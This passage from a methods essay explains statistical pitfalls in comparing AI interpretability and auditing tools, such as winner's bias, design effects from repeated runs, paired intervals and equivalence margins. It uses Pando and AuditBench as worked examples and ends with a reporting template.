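A tool may lose because the researchers put too little effort into tuning it. If its best setting was the highest or lowest they tried, or its score was still rising when they stopped, further search might have helped. Sheshadri and colleagues tried nine steering strengths, 11 filter thresholds for the autoencoder and 15 for the logit lens, and each time the best value was neither the highest nor the lowest tried. But they judged the settings by the evidence in a tool's output, not by how well the agent used it, so other settings might have worked better for the agent. They think further work could improve the results.

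Their paper lists searches of this kind only for white-box tools, so it contains no evidence that the black-box tools did better because of a longer search over settings. Insufficient tuning is even less likely to explain the poor results of the tools in the CHIVE experiment, because a strong model searched overnight and failed to improve them.

### Reporting the best of many variants

Suppose a team tests 18 variants of a tool and reports the best one. The size of the resulting bias depends on three assumptions:

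- All 18 variants are useless, so their true scores equal the baseline's.
- Each measured score has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of 1.4 points. This is roughly the value for Pando's averages, whose 90% margins are about 2.3 points.
- The errors are independent and follow a normal distribution.

The highest of 18 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.82 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 1.4 points, the best-scoring variant will therefore look about 1.82 × 1.4 = 2.5 points better than it is. For comparison, relevance patching in Pando gained 4.7 points over the examples alone.

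When all variants face the same test items, their errors are not independent, because an unusually easy set raises every score. This shared error doesn't help any one variant win, so the bias is smaller. If the errors of any two variants have correlation c, sharing items multiplies the bias by √(1 − c). With an assumed c of 0.8, it falls to 1.1 points. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) compared theoretical ceilings on this bias with the bias in real selections. In the middle half of cases, the ceiling was 1.5 to 3.3 times the actual bias when each candidate had its own items, and 4.5 to 11.7 times when they shared them, partly because real candidates are seldom exactly tied.

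Zhong and colleagues tested 18 agent variants in Pando and reported the best from each family. Selection cannot explain the success of relevance patching, because they list only two gradient methods and report both. Selection did favour the autoencoders, which had five variants, but even the best of these did not outperform the examples alone. Knowing the number of variants in each family therefore makes this negative result stronger.

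An automated search is also biased if it keeps every change that seems to help. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a change that lowers the true score by e, measured with noise of the same size. When it looks like an improvement, its measured effect is on average 1.53e too high. If e is 1.4 points, the change would appear in those cases to raise the score by an average of 0.7 points.

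The reported score should therefore come from fresh data. Pando's 78-variant search used one scenario for development, and its final agent beat relevance patching by 2.0 points on that scenario. The lead was 1.4 points on the other two scenarios and 0.8 on models with false explanations. Selecting variants by their development scores would produce this pattern, though differences this small could also be due to chance.

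### Repeated runs on one model

AuditBench has 16 runs on each of 56 models for every set of tools. These count as 896 observations if the question is how well the tools work on those 56 models. For estimating how the tools would do on other models, the sample size is 56, and a seventeenth run on the same model adds very little. The US standards institute NIST makes this distinction in its guidance AI 800-3, which separates accuracy on the items in a benchmark from accuracy on similar items outside it.

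*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the standard correction, called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of runs per model and r is the intraclass correlation, which is 0 if runs on the same model are no more alike than runs on different models, and 1 if they always agree. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the approximate number of independent runs they are equivalent to. With m = 16 and r = 0.5, the design effect is 8.5, so 16 runs are equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones. Adding more runs per model can never raise this number above 1/r, which is 2 in this example.

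AuditBench does not give a value for r, so 0.5 is an assumption, and probably a low one. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured 0.59 to 0.95 for language models that write code. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found 0.50 to 0.93 when models rated the same item ten times, which made the ten ratings equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

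The table applies the correction to two results, the lead of scaffolded text completion over ordinary chat on all the models, and the average gain from white-box tools on the group where they helped most. It makes these further assumptions:

- r is the same for both methods in a comparison.
- The two methods' results are independent, which ignores the fact that they faced the same models.
- The models are a random sample of the models one cares about.
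- The white-box average counts as a single tool with 16 runs per model.
- The errors follow a normal distribution.

| | Scaffolded text completion v chat | White-box tools v chat |
|---|---|---|
| Success rates | 58.0% v 35.5% | 46.9% v 40.2% |
| Models | 56 | 14 |
| Runs per method | 896 | 224 |
| Equivalent independent runs | 105 | 26 |
| Difference | 22.5 points | 6.7 points |
| Standard error of the difference | 6.7 points | 13.6 points |
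| 95% interval | 9 to 36 points | −20 to 33 points |

The interval for scaffolded text completion's lead excludes zero even with r = 1, when it runs from 5 to 41 points. The interval for the white-box gain includes zero, and would do so even if every run were independent. Including the runs of all five white-box tools barely narrows that interval, because they come from the same 14 models.

The 56 models share 14 behaviours. If runs on different versions of a behaviour were as alike as runs on one model, the 64 runs per behaviour would have a design effect of 32.5, and the interval for scaffolded text completion would widen to between −3 and 48 points. Runs on different versions are probably less alike than that, since this tool's success depends heavily on how a model was trained, but the published averages are not enough to confirm this.

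The comparison with chat is also one of 12, and the more comparisons a researcher runs, the more likely it is that at least one will look significant by chance. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, offers Holm's correction across every comparison run, including those that might be left out of the paper. Holm's method requires the smallest of 12 p-values to be below 0.05/12, or about 0.004. Under the assumptions in the list, scaffolded text completion has a p-value of about 0.0008, so it passes.

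### Comparing methods item by item

The calculation above discards useful information. A tester can compare two methods item by item if both are tested on the same items, for example if a tool and a prompt each classify the same 500 texts. Differences in difficulty between items then cancel out.

| | Prompt right | Prompt wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tool right | 385 | 35 |
| Tool wrong | 15 | 65 |

The tool is right on 84% of the texts and the prompt on 80%. Treating these as two separate samples gives a standard error of 2.4 points for the difference and a 95% interval from −0.8 to 8.8. A paired analysis uses only the 50 texts on which the methods disagree, and the tool is right on 35 of them. This reduces the standard error to 1.4 points and narrows the interval to 1.3 to 6.7, which excludes zero. Both calculations assume that the texts are independent.

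Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how to get the paired standard error from two published ones:

SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2c · SE_A · SE_B)

In this formula, c is the correlation between the methods' scores on the same items. Miller recommends publishing c with the paired difference so that readers don't have to guess it. When items come in groups, such as several questions about one passage, the paired calculation must also allow for the grouping. On one reading test, he found that allowing for grouping tripled the standard error of a model's score.

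Zhong and colleagues give a margin of error for each method's score but not for the differences between methods, although they tested every method on the same models. Their results by rule size suggest a value for c. Without explanations, the language-model agents all scored 92% to 97% on rules that use one field and 57% to 61% on rules that use four. This shared difficulty alone would make c about 0.5. The true value is probably higher, because the agents also saw the same examples. The table uses 0.5 and 0.8 for c, and assumes independent models and normal errors.

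| Comparison, without explanations | Difference | 95% interval, unpaired | Paired, c = 0.5 | Paired, c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching v examples only | +4.7 | 1.0 to 8.4 | 2.1 to 7.3 | 3.0 to 6.4 |
| Relevance patching v vote over decision trees | +2.6 | −1.0 to 6.2 | 0.0 to 5.2 | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| Autoencoder features v examples only | −0.1 | −4.0 to 3.8 | −2.8 to 2.6 | −1.8 to 1.6 |

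Pairing matters most in the second row, which compares the best tool with the strongest available baseline. The unpaired interval leaves it unclear whether the tool helped, while a paired interval would probably show a small gain.

Pairing also makes repeated runs more valuable. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes noise due to the choice of questions from noise in a model's answers to them. Pairing removes much of the first kind, and averaging several answers to each question reduces the second. Without either technique, two models have to differ by about 12 points on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, to reach a p-value of 0.05. Pairing alone lowers this to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

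The same approach could make the white-box gain in AuditBench statistically significant. If the tools had raised every model's success rate by the same amount, pairing would shrink the margin of error from 27 points to about 6.5, just under the measured gain of 6.7. The gains varied between models, so the true margin is wider. The paper plots a success rate for every tool and model, and anyone with those figures can calculate the true margin.

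### What a tie means

A difference that is not statistically significant may mean that two methods are equally good, or that the study was too small to tell. To distinguish these cases, readers need to know the smallest effect the study could have detected. This is usually defined as the true difference that would produce a significant result 80% of the time, about 2.8 times the standard error.

For the white-box tools on 14 AuditBench models, the smallest gain an unpaired analysis can reliably detect is 2.8 × 13.6 = 38 points, so the lack of a significant gain is almost no evidence about whether the tools help. For the autoencoders in Pando, with c = 0.5, the smallest detectable gain is 3.9 points. That negative result is much more informative, though the test could still have missed a gain of two points.

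This calculation is most useful before the experiment. In an example that Miller considers realistic, detecting a three-point difference takes about 970 independent questions, even with paired scores. In another of his examples, which has 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

To claim a tie, researchers should first decide the largest difference that would not matter. If a gain below three points would not justify running an autoencoder, the margin is three points either way, and the methods tie if the whole interval for their difference lies between −3 and 3. By this rule, Pando's autoencoder features tie with the examples alone under either assumed value of c, but not in the unpaired analysis. Choosing the margin after seeing the result would make the test worthless, because a wide enough margin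 always produces a tie.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) fixes such bounds in advance and compares two samples from the same model, where any apparent difference must be an error. The method it builds on also included positive controls, which are cases with a known effect. Someone testing an interpretability tool could include a model on which the tool is known to work. If the tool fails there too, the set-up is probably at fault.

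A tie still helps someone choosing a method, because they can pick the one that needs fewer resources. But if both methods score close to 100%, the task was too easy to separate them, and they may differ on a harder one.

### A reporting template

The table lists what a report of a comparison should contain and grades Pando as an example. The first row follows a position paper on causality by Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), who ask researchers to name the exact quantity their method estimates. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) propose guidelines for auditing interpretability studies, which include reporting negative cases, but warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour.

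| Item | What to report | Zhong and colleagues on Pando |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The quantity compared, and the result that would count against the method | Met: added accuracy in predicting a model's answers |
| Scope | Whether the result concerns these items or similar new ones | Met: the margins treat the models as a sample |
| Ledger | What each side could use and did use, with one-off costs and costs per query | Partly met: the agents had the same examples and prompts, but only the vote over trees used the form of the rule |
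| Baselines and controls | Every baseline run, and a control that removes the tool's information | Partly met: strong baselines, but no agent with swapped tool output |
| Tuning | Variants, hours and cost for each side, and how the search worked | Partly met: the automated search has a stated time and cost, but only the tool side had one |
| Data split | What served for development, and how often anyone scored the test set | Partly met: the search used one scenario, but the researchers checked the others after each improvement |
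| Unit | The number of independent units, the runs on each, and anything they share | Met: 240 models per average, rather than 21,600 predictions |
| Result | The difference from the strongest baseline, with a paired interval that allows for grouping | Partly met: a margin for each score but none for differences |
| Sensitivity | The smallest detectable effect, and the margin that counts as a tie | Not met |
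| Selection | All comparisons run, including failures, with a correction for their number | Partly met: weak variants and discarded attempts appear, but the p-values are unadjusted, as the paper acknowledges |
| Materials | Prompts, code and whatever else others need to repeat the analysis | Met: the models, code and evaluation system are public |

Pando does better than this column may suggest, because the two missing calculations need no new experiments. The researchers could use each model's scores to replace the assumed correlations with measured ones and to report the smallest gain they could have detected. An equal search for the baseline would cost more. The search for a better tool took about 25 hours and $600. Spending the same time and money searching for better prompts that use only the ten examples would show how much of the 4.7-point gain remains.
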